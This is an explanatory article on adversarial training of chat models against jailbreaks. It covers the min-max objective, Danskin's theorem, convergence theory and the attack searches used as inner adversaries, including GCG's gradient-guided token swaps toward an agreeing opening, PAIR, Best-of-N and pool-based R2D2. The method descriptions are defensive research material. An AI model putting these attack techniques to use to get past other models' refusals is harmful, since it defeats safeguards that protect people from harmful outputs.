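# Worst-case adversarial training of language models: the min-max objective, its costs and its failures

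## What is the min-max objective, and how does it differ from ordinary training?

Worst-case adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to perform well on inputs chosen to make it fail. A search procedure, the *inner adversary*, looks for inputs on which the model does badly. The model, the *outer learner*, trains on those inputs, and then the search starts again on the updated model. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s. Since 2024, several groups have applied it to chat models, mainly to keep them from helping with harmful requests.

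A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers. The model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine what it does with those vectors. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. The *gradient* of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, to teach *refusal*, which means declining requests such as one for help with a phishing email. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the model to give the harmful answer anyway.

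### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for the desired output and L for the loss. E means the average over examples drawn from the distribution D. In practice, developers average over a finite training set that they hope resembles D.

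Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The new symbol δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the *perturbation set*, the set of all changes the adversary may make. For each example, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any change in Δ can cause, called the example's *robust loss*. The outer minimum is taken over the parameters θ, to make the average robust loss as low as possible. The order matters because the adversary chooses δ after θ is set, so any change to θ can change which input is worst.

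If the robust loss of an example is close to zero, no allowed change to that example fools the model, including changes nobody has thought of yet, because the maximum is taken over the whole set Δ. This inference requires the true maximum, and a search that misses it underestimates the loss. The inference also doesn't apply to changes outside Δ. "Worst-case" refers to the worst change to each example, but the objective still averages over examples, so a model can do terribly on one request in a thousand and still score well.

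To see how far the two objectives can differ, suppose Δ allows exactly 100 wordings of a single request and there are two candidate models.

| | Loss on 99 wordings | Loss on the last wording | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ordinary training, with wordings drawn at random, selects A because its average loss is five times lower, while the min-max objective selects B because its worst loss is twenty times lower.

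Which model is better depends on who writes the prompts. If people type whatever wording occurs to them and mistakes do little harm, as in translating menus, A is the sensible choice and B gives up quality for no benefit. If people search for the bad wording and share it, A's average loss no longer reflects how it performs in use. In this example, A's expected loss exceeds B's once about 4% of users know the bad wording.

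Whether B is safe depends on what a loss of 0.05 means. B is safe in any ordinary sense if it means a slightly too informative refusal. But if it means a 5% chance of the full harmful answer on every try, an attacker who repeats the request will more likely than not succeed within 14 attempts, so the worst-case loss must be very low to protect against a patient attacker.

### Origins in image classification

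Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to photographs, choosing each change to maximise the network's prediction error, and produced a misclassified near-copy of every sample for every network they studied. They also trained a small network for reading handwritten digits on a mix of ordinary data and a pool of adversarial examples, continuously replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of each layer, a method that resembles later latent attacks on language models.

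Their search was too slow for routine use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moved every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raised the loss. Each training update used fresh examples made against the current network, weighted equally with clean ones. The error rate on digits attacked this way dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%.

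In a control experiment in the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether merely training on more varied data could replace worst-case training. They trained two more networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. Those networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits, so the noise gave almost no protection. A linear unit shows why. If it has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε, with the sign chosen to match its weight's sign, shifts the output by εmn. That shift grows with the number of inputs. Random noise with zero mean shifts the output by zero on average, because the positive and negative shifts cancel. In an image with hundreds of pixels, the worst small change therefore has a much larger effect than a typical one, and training on typical changes gives little protection against the worst.

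Mądry and colleagues then supplied the formula above, which they traced to the statistician Abraham Wald's work on minimising the maximum risk. They used many small gradient steps as the inner adversary. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 45.8% under the strongest attack they reported. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Choosing between these networks is a real example of the choice between models A and B, because the adversarially trained network was 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

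### What changes with language models

Adding faint noise to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat, so image researchers can keep the label y fixed while δ varies, as long as Δ contains only small changes. Researchers working with text can't rely on the size of a change in this way, because replacing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can leave a harmful request as harmful as before.

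Safety researchers have responded by changing the requirement. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe a move from label invariance to output safety: the model should produce no harmful content, whichever prompt happens to elicit it. The prompt counts as a trigger, and its exact meaning need not survive the attack. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write an objective that is equivalent to this one:

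$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} P_{\theta}\big(h(x,y)=1 \,\big|\, x'\big)\Big]$$

Now x is a harmful request, and A(x) is the set of prompts x′ that the adversary can build from it, for example by adding a suffix or rephrasing. P_θ is a probability over the model's possible replies y to x′. Here y is a reply sampled from the model, not the correct answer supplied with the data as before. The function h is 1 if that reply gives real help with the original request x and 0 otherwise.

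No list of correct answers exists, and people cannot read hundreds of thousands of replies, so researchers use a classifier or another language model to compute h. Both 2026 papers use StrongREJECT, a judge that scores a reply's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and count anything above 0.5 as harmful. Judges make mistakes, and these carry over into training. For example, Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that a model, given the opening words of a compliant answer, continued with a blog post arguing that gambling addicts should never take payday loans. The judge scored it 0.56, so it counted as a successful attack.

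The new objective also has a trivial solution, because a language model that refuses everything brings h to zero for every prompt. An image classifier that always answers "cat", by contrast, has a high loss, since most images show something else. Developers therefore add a *retain set*, ordinary prompts on which the model must stay useful, and balance the loss on those prompts against h. On the attacked prompts, they usually train the model towards a prescribed safe reply, the *refusal target*, as a practical substitute for minimising h directly.

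*HarmBench* (2024), a test suite for attacks on language models, included an early version of this approach called R2D2, which trained the chat model Zephyr 7B against automated attacks. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the R2D2 model outscored Koala 13B and came near Mistral 7B Instruct, two other chat models. *HarmBench* took this as evidence that such training need not harm performance. The standard Zephyr 7B scored substantially higher, but it had been through an extra stage of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversarial training.

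### The attacks, and how to count their successes

Attacks on language models differ first in what they alter. A *discrete attack* searches over actual tokens, so that anyone could type the result. A *continuous attack* makes small changes to the embeddings, which need not correspond to any text, and a *latent attack* does the same to the activations of the model's hidden layers. Four discrete attacks recur throughout the literature:

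- **GCG** (greedy coordinate gradient) uses gradients to propose token replacements and keeps the best one, over and over. The result often looks like gibberish.
- **PAIR** has a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly after reading the target's replies.
- **Best-of-N** (BoN) tries many random variations of a prompt until one works.
- **Inpainting** starts from a harmful reply and samples natural prompts likely to precede it. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, including the beginning.

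Any of them becomes an *adaptive attack* when somebody designs or tunes it against the particular defence under test.

The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test cases on which an attack produces the failure. For N harmful requests, Akhondzadeh and colleagues define the rate of attack a as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j h_{iaj}$$

where the last term is 1 if attempt j of attack a on request i drew a harmful reply. The maximum means that one success is enough. Best-of-N gets 1,000 variations per request in their tests, and a model that refuses 999 of them has still failed on that request. If model B from the earlier example gave the full harmful answer 5% of the time, its ASR under this attack would be practically 100%.

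*Best-of-All ASR* extends the maximum to a collection of attacks by measuring the share of requests that at least one of them breaks. For one adversarially trained model, Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured success rates of 6% for GCG, 35% for PAIR, 11% for Inpainting, and 1% each for Best-of-N and repeating the request. The Best-of-All figure was 44%, higher than the rate for any single attack, because different attacks broke different requests.

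### One round of the loop

The same paper records the training loop in unusual detail. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, using 100 harmful requests. They used the four attacks above and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and made about 228,000 attempts per round. They kept the prompts whose replies the judge scored as harmful, up to 16 for each pairing of request and attack. They then fine-tuned the model on those prompts and ordinary ones, and attacked it again.

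| Model under attack | Successful attempts | Prompts kept for training | Requests broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32,894 | 5,784 | 99 |
| After 1 round | 2,986 | 1,433 | 98 |
| After 2 rounds | 230 | 149 | 47 |
| After 3 rounds | 66 | 53 | 20 |
| After 4 rounds | 11 | 11 | 9 |

The first round removed 91% of the successes but barely changed the number of requests that some attack could break. The average case improved much more than the worst case, as can happen in theory, and it took further rounds to bring the worst case down. On 100 requests kept out of training, Best-of-All ASR fell from 100% to 90% after one round, 22% after three and 14% after five. The nearly empty pool at the end of the table therefore overstates how safe the model is on requests it has not trained on.

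A developer could instead collect the 5,784 prompts once and train on them until the model refuses them all. This would be ordinary training on unusual data, because it minimises an average over a larger dataset and does not recompute the maximum when θ changes. The records suggest that it would miss changes in the model's weaknesses, since the fixed prompts would still be weighted towards the original model's failures. GCG had the most successes against the original model, with 13,282. After one round, it accounted for 170 successes and Inpainting for 2,290. After three rounds, GCG led again, with 36 of 66.

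It is less clear how much of the improvement came from refreshing the attacks. The Inpainting prompts were a fixed set, so for that attack each round only re-tested old prompts on the new model. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also note that they did not run a control with the same amount of training on a fixed pool, so they cannot attribute the improvement specifically to fresh attacks.

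## When does training on the adversary's finds lower the worst-case loss?

Each round of training improves the model on the prompts the attacks found. The min-max objective is to lower the maximum loss over every prompt the adversary could have used, and improving the model on the found prompts does not necessarily do that. A theorem that J. M. Danskin published in 1966 gives conditions under which it does.

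### Danskin's theorem

For a single training example, let g(θ, δ) be the loss at parameters θ when the adversary makes the change δ. The robust loss is φ(θ), the maximum of g over all δ in the perturbation set Δ. It is awkward to differentiate, because the worst δ can change whenever θ does. Danskin showed that a developer can ignore this dependence when working out the slope. In the version that Mądry and colleagues use, Δ must be compact (for a set of vectors, closed and bounded), and the gradient of g with respect to θ must exist and vary continuously. Then

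$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h^{\top}\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

The left side is the rate at which the robust loss changes as θ moves in the direction h. Δ*(θ) is the set of all changes that attain the maximum. If only one change δ* attains it, the formula reduces to

$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

A developer can therefore find the worst input, hold it fixed and take an ordinary gradient step on it. If the gradient isn't zero and the step is small enough, the robust loss falls. For example, if the list of prompts is finite and one is strictly the worst, every other prompt has a lower loss by some margin, and a small enough step lowers the worst prompt's loss without closing that margin.

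### Ties for the worst input

Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to draw the stronger conclusion that the gradient at any maximising input gives a descent direction, even if several inputs tie. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a simple counterexample in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is θδ, where the adversary chooses δ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0, so they all tie. If the adversary returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so training moves θ below zero and |θ| rises, however small the step is.

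The formula shows that the robust loss rises along the gradient. Mądry and colleagues mistakenly inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. A maximum can rise in both directions, as |θ|, the maximum of θ and −θ, does at zero.

In this example θ = 0 was already the best value, so no step could have helped. Ties can also spoil a step when there is room for improvement. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and a request has two wordings with these losses:

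$$L_1 = 1+3a+b,\qquad L_2 = 1-a+b$$

At a = b = 0, both losses are 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 on wording 1 moves a to −0.3 and b to −0.1. The loss on wording 1 drops to 0, but the loss on wording 2 rises to 1.2, so the worst-case loss increases. Lowering b alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

A training run can recover from one bad step. If the adversary then correctly returns wording 2, the next three steps bring the worst loss to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and four steps on b alone would also have ended at 0.6. Such recovery is typical when the loss is *convex* in the parameters, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses the fact that the worst-case loss is then convex too. The gradient at any maximising input is then a subgradient. Stepping against it may raise the loss on one step, but repeated steps lead to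 the minimum if they shrink suitably. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Exact ties between real-valued losses are probably rare, but near ties cause the same problem when steps are a realistic size. If wording 2's loss had started at 0.99, the same step would have raised it to 1.19. Mądry and colleagues found many near ties on images, where attacks from different starting points ended far apart but with very similar losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) raises the same concern for text models.

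Latorre and colleagues proposed collecting several maximising inputs and computing the direction that lowers the robust loss fastest given all of them. In the example with two wordings, that direction is b alone. On CIFAR-10 their method gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But the standard method still performed better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both common components, and they report that current theory can't explain why. It is therefore unclear how much harm the false corollary does in practice. Training on many found prompts at once should reduce that harm anyway. Akhondzadeh and colleagues kept about 58 prompts per broken request in their first round, so each request pulled the parameters in more than one direction.

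### What carries over to language models

| What the argument needs | What it is needed for | Does it hold for a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the true maximum | The gradient belongs to the worst input | No |
| Only one input attains the maximum | The gradient is a descent direction | Doubtful, because of near ties |
| The set of inputs is compact | A maximum exists | Yes, if prompts have a maximum length |
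| The loss is smooth in the parameters | The gradient exists | Almost everywhere |
| The robust loss is convex in the parameters | Repeated descent reaches the lowest value | No |

The theorem allows discrete inputs, because a finite list of prompts is compact and the loss needs to be smooth only in the parameters. But discreteness affects the search. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the search for a suffix as a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens.

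Researchers working on images can at least search for higher losses by following the gradient with respect to pixel values. Mądry and colleagues restarted that search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This suggests the search was getting close to the maximum, although they concede that the experiment can't rule out an isolated higher peak.

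They also defended searches that stop at a local maximum, on the grounds that the theorem still applies to an adversary confined to the subset of Δ in which the found input is the worst. This is correct, but the subset may be tiny, and the guarantee doesn't extend beyond it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the outer step can be misleading when the search result is far from optimal, and adds that practitioners usually stop the search early. In the example with two wordings, if the search returned wording 1 every time, the loss on wording 1 would fall by 1 per step while the loss on wording 2 rose by 0.2 per step. The developer would see steady progress, but the true worst-case loss would keep rising.

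*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an approximate search. It relies instead on experience with images, where the method does seem to give good robustness, at least against the kind of change used in training.

### Who moves first

In the min-max objective, the developer moves first and the attacker responds. If the attacker had to commit first, the developer would do at least as well:

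$$\max_{\delta}\min_{\theta} f(\theta,\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\max_{\delta} f(\theta,\delta)$$

For example, suppose a developer can install only one of two filters, and each stops a different one of two attacks. An attacker who sees the filter first can always get through by using the attack it doesn't stop, but if the attacker has to announce the attack first, the developer can install the filter that stops it. Anyone can probe a released chat model before attacking it, so the right-hand side, where the attacker chooses second, is the one that matters for safety.

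Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stress that adversarial training is a leader-follower game of this kind. Many earlier analyses treated such problems as simultaneous games and looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The order of play doesn't affect the game's value if f is convex in the leader's choice and concave in the follower's (under mild conditions), but neural networks satisfy neither requirement. Jin and colleagues give sin(x + y) as an example of a smooth function with no Nash equilibrium in definite choices. The maximising player can always choose y to make the function 1, and the minimising player can always choose x to make it −1, so at least one of them can always gain by changing their choice. A leader-follower solution, however, always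 exists for a continuous function on compact sets.

Ignoring the order can stop training from converging. Take f(x, y) = xy, where one player lowers f by changing x and the other raises it by changing y. The equilibrium is (0, 0). Cevher uses this game to compare update rules, and one step of size 0.1 from (1, 1) is enough to tell them apart:

| Update rule | New point | Squared distance from (0, 0) |
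|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Both players move simultaneously | (0.9, 1.1) | 2.02 |
| The y-player responds to the new x | (0.9, 1.09) | 1.998 |
| Both look one step ahead (extra-gradient) | (0.89, 1.09) | 1.980 |

When both players step at the same time, their squared distance from the solution grows by 1% per step and reaches about 5.4 after 100 steps, so they spiral outwards. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. If the players take turns, they stay on a closed loop around the solution. In the extra-gradient method, each player updates using the gradient at the point a trial step would reach, which shrinks the squared distance by about 1% per step.

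A full inner search prevents the circling. If y is restricted to values between −1 and 1 and the adversary finds the best y before every move of x, the learner is minimising |x|. From x = 1, the adversary chooses y = 1 each time, so x falls by 0.1 per step, reaches 0 after ten steps and then stays within 0.1 of 0. In theory, it is therefore better to search thoroughly before each small update of the model, but this takes a lot of compute when the search runs over text. The circling matters more when developers also train the adversary, a setup covered in its own section below.

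Training can also circle when the learner adapts too completely. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan et al., 2022) studies adversarial training of linear classifiers when each side fully optimises against the other's last move. Suppose a feature averages +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, and the adversary can shift it by up to 0.7. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts the averages to −0.4 and +0.4. Refitting the classifier to the shifted data makes the weight negative. The adversary then shifts the original averages the other way, to +1.0 and −1.0, and the next refit makes the weight positive again.

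Balcan and colleagues prove that, with enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges. Yet their game has an equilibrium, and its unique classifier ignores these features. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Rajput and colleagues, 2019) reports a related contrast for data that a flat boundary can separate. Refitting an arbitrary loss-minimising classifier after each attack may take exponentially many rounds to reach a large safety margin, while gradient updates need only polynomially many.

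Akhondzadeh and colleagues' loop shows a hint of such back-and-forth, because GCG and Inpainting swapped places as the most productive attack. But the total number of successes fell in every round, so the model was making overall progress against these attacks.

### When the two sides use different losses

So far we have assumed that the adversary raises the same loss that the learner lowers. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that this is a mistake in image classification, because the shared loss is only a stand-in for the number of misclassifications, which is what developers care about. That number has no useful gradient, so developers use the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so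 the learner limits the error when it lowers the bound. But the adversary can raise the bound without causing any error.

With 1,000 classes, one change to an image can leave the correct class with a probability just above 0.001 and every other class at or below 0.001. The loss is about 6.9, but the answer is still right because the correct class ranks first. Another change can give the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy picks the first change because its loss is higher, and so misses the error.

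Robey and colleagues have the adversary maximise the *margin*, the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, while the learner still minimises cross-entropy. If the largest possible margin for an image is not positive, that image has no adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, their method reached robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training. The adversary and the learner can thus use different losses and keep the guarantee, provided that the adversary's loss identifies real failures and the learner's loss bounds them.

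Common language-model versions also use two losses, but without that connection. Xhonneux and colleagues start from the min-max formula and then train on something else, an approach they take over from *HarmBench*. With f_θ(y | x) as the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, their objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)\big]$$

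$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

Here y is a fixed refusal and ŷ is a particular harmful reply. The adversary's only objective is to make ŷ more likely. The learner's objective is to make y more likely and ŷ less likely. The learner's loss also includes a usefulness term, which a later section covers. In a true min-max, the adversary would maximise the learner's whole loss.

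Suppose Δ contains two attacked prompts, with invented probabilities:

| Prompt | Probability of ŷ | Probability of y | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 80% | −2.1 |
| Q | 5% | 0.1% | 3.9 |

The adversary returns P because ŷ is more likely given P than given Q. But Q is far worse for the learner, because the model almost never gives the refusal in response to Q. It puts 94.9% of its probability on other replies, which may contain the same instructions as ŷ in different words.

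This breaks the min-max guarantee that a low loss on the adversary's best input means a low loss on every input in Δ. Here a low loss on P implies nothing about the loss on Q. If the search is exact, the only remaining guarantee is that no change in Δ makes ŷ more likely than δ* does. That covers only one wording of the harmful answer, and an attacker would accept any wording.

Xhonneux and colleagues mentioned two ways to fix the mismatch: an attack that makes the refusal less likely, or two separate attacks, one for each term. They left this for future work and noted that two attacks would require more computation. Their training improved robustness to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on five models, though they tested it on only 40 harmful requests. The method is useful despite the mismatch, but the support for it is experimental, and success against those attacks doesn't establish the missing bound.

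### Softer versions of the maximum

A maximum puts all its weight on one input, which is why ties and missed prompts matter so much. *Distributionally robust optimisation* has the adversary choose a probability distribution Q over inputs, from a set 𝒰 of permitted distributions:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x)\big]$$

Training is ordinary if 𝒰 contains only the original data distribution. If 𝒰 contains every distribution, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst input, so the objective is again the maximum loss over inputs. Useful choices of 𝒰 lie between these extremes. Cevher describes a version for images in which the adversary also picks the class with the highest average robust loss. A developer could do the same with kinds of harmful request, so that good results on fraud don't offset bad results on weapons.

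*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) replaces the single worst change to each image with a distribution of changes. The space of all such distributions may not be compact, so Danskin's theorem doesn't apply directly. One solution in the paper is to search only normal distributions squeezed into the permitted range.

The *soft maximum* is a simple formula with a similar effect:

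$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta L}\big]$$

The soft maximum approaches the average loss as β approaches zero, and the maximum loss as β grows. Model A in the previous section had a loss of 0 on 99 wordings and 1 on the last. With β = 10, its soft maximum is log(0.99 + 0.01e¹⁰)/10, or about 0.54, between its average of 0.01 and its maximum of 1. Model B, with a loss of 0.05 on every wording, has a soft maximum of 0.05 for any β. Model A therefore has the lower soft maximum when β is below about 2.8, and Model B has the lower one above that, so a developer who is more concerned about the worst case would choose a larger β.

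The soft maximum is also a case of distributional robustness. It equals the highest score an adversary can get by choosing any distribution Q, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the original distribution. A larger β shrinks the penalty. For model A with β = 10, this adversary raises the weight of the bad wording from 1% to 99.6%. The training gradient averages over all inputs with these weights, so inputs with equal loss count equally. In the earlier example with losses L₁ and L₂, a step on the averaged gradient leaves the worst loss at 1 instead of raising it to 1.2.

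A soft maximum can still understate rare failures. If the bad wording came up once in a million prompts instead of once in a hundred, model A's soft maximum at β = 10 would be about 0.002, and A would look better than B again. Raising β gives the wording enough weight in the formula, but the developer still has to estimate the expectation from samples. Random samples will hardly ever include that wording, so using a soft maximum for jailbreaks still requires a search.

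### Convergence and the need for data

The general results on convergence are discouraging. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) shows that for smooth functions that are neither convex for the minimising player nor concave for the maximising one, deciding whether even an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard. Approximate local solutions always exist if the approximation is loose enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. Gradient descent, by contrast, finds approximate local minima of an ordinary loss efficiently.

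In adversarial training, the set of allowed perturbations does not depend on the model's parameters. Whether the min-max problem stays hard under such separate constraints was an open question for several years, until *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proved that it does. These theorems are about the hardest functions in a broad class, so they don't show that training any particular language model is hard. But they do rule out a general guarantee that alternating gradient steps converge quickly, unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy. Jin and colleagues identify the favourable case, in which the developer can efficiently find the inner maximum, at least approximately, for any setting of the parameters. The problem then reduces to minimising the robust loss, and efficiency guarantees become possible. Even then, training is not guaranteed to reach the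 lowest robust loss.

Even the lowest achievable worst-case loss may be high. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes learned to predict one class for every image, although the same networks could learn the task from ordinary examples.

Low robust loss on the training examples must also extend to new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this can take significantly more examples than ordinary learning, even in a simple model of the data. The gap holds for every training algorithm and every type of model, because a smaller set of examples doesn't contain enough information. They observed a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets.

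Later work, reviewed in the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), found that the number of extra examples robust learning needs depends on the data distribution. For two overlapping bell-shaped classes, the adversary in effect moves the class centres closer together without changing the scatter, so robust learning needs at least as many examples as ordinary learning. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) shows that, for some perceptible changes to the input, adversarial training on too little data can leave a classifier less robust than ordinary training would, even though it helps when data are plentiful.

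All these results concern classifiers with fixed labels, so they don't show how many harmful requests a chat model needs in training. The experiment by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, which used only 100 training requests, is somewhat encouraging. After three rounds, attacks succeeded on held-out requests about as often as on the training requests. The comparison is rough, and the held-out requests came from similar material, but the model had evidently learned something more general than 100 separate refusals.

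## How does the adversary search when the input is text?

Text is hard to search because tokens can't be changed slightly. A text attack has to replace one token with another, and the gradient is a reliable guide only to small changes. An image attack can change every colour value slightly, recompute the gradient and repeat. The number of possible inputs doesn't by itself explain the difficulty. There are |V|^m suffixes of m tokens from a vocabulary V, or about 10⁹⁰ for 20 tokens, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible versions if each of its 3,072 colour values may move by up to 8 levels in either direction.

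Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, say that earlier automatic attacks did poorly largely because tokens are discrete. Researchers now search over tokens, embeddings or the activations of hidden layers. Searching over embeddings or activations makes the gradient easier to follow, but the attacks it finds correspond less closely to anything a user could type.

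### Searching over tokens

GCG, the method that Zou and colleagues introduced, needs a loss for the adversary to lower. The probability of one particular harmful answer is a poor choice, because a request has many possible harmful answers and the model may find another one more natural. GCG instead tries to make the model begin with a sentence that agrees to help and restates the request. A model that has started this way usually goes on to give the harmful content. The restatement is there for a reason: if the target were only a word of agreement, a suffix could change the subject and get a cheerful yes to a different request. With t as the target opening and x as the whole prompt, the adversary minimises

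$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p_\theta(t \mid x)$$

One step of GCG works as follows:

1. Represent each suffix token as a list of |V| numbers, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 for all others. The gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers gives an estimate, for every position and every possible token, of how a replacement would change the loss.
2. At each position, keep the k tokens with the most promising estimates.
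3. Draw B replacements at random from those candidates, each changing a single token, and run the model on each one to get the actual loss.
4. Make the replacement with the lowest actual loss, then start again.

The third step is necessary because the gradient estimates are unreliable. A replacement with a predicted loss reduction of 1.5 might instead raise the loss by 0.4, because swapping a token is too large a change for the gradient to estimate reliably. Testing every replacement is impractical, since a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 640,000 single-token replacements. A typical B of 512 covers less than 0.1% of them. The published algorithm also accepts the best candidate in the batch even when it is worse than the current prompt, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

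Small changes to this procedure have a large effect. An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost identical, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues tried to make the chat model Vicuna produce each of 100 target texts exactly. GCG succeeded on 88, AutoPrompt on 25, and two other gradient-based methods, PEZ and GBDA, on none. Testing Vicuna with AutoPrompt alone would therefore have badly underestimated its worst-case loss, and nobody knows how much GCG underestimates it.

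Zou and colleagues also extended GCG to find one suffix that works on many requests. They summed the losses over several requests and models, adding each new request once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. Some of the resulting suffixes succeeded against commercial models whose parameters they couldn't see. A developer training a model can compute its gradients directly, so the inner adversary can use the simpler version of GCG, which finds a separate suffix for each request.

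### Keeping a pool of attacks

GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one adversarial prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters, which is too long to run from scratch at every training update. R2D2, the training method from *HarmBench*, avoids this by keeping a pool of 180 adversarial prompts throughout training, each with its own target text. At every update, R2D2 draws eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains the model on the results together with ordinary chat data. The improved prompts stay in the pool. Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

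The idea of reusing suffixes comes from faster versions of adversarial training for images. One update changes the model only slightly, so a suffix that nearly worked before the update should still be a good starting point after it. In the reported run of 500 updates, R2D2 spread 20,000 GCG steps over about 500 suffixes, an average of 40 each. A given prompt comes up about once in 22 updates, so the rest of the pool is always somewhat out of date. The model's training gradient comes from an input that is probably well short of the worst one.

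R2D2 still made the model more robust to GCG. GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time on the trained model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which had been the most robust models without R2D2. GCG could no longer reach a low loss on the trained model. The model also resisted every other attack in the test suite better than the standard Zephyr 7B, although the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. *HarmBench* contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Jain and colleagues, who trained on a fixed set of attack prompts and reported negative results. The experiments differed in several other ways, so the comparison only suggests that updating the attacks during training caused the improvement.

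### Searching over embeddings

Training language models with small changes to their embeddings was already common before chat models existed. FreeLB, SMART and ALUM, all from around 2020, applied this technique to models such as BERT, which researchers mostly used to classify text. A model that gives the same answer when its embeddings shift slightly tends to do better on new examples, so these methods used an adversary to find the shifts that changed the answer most. Xhonneux and colleagues describe this work as aiming for generalisation and performance on standard tasks more than safety.

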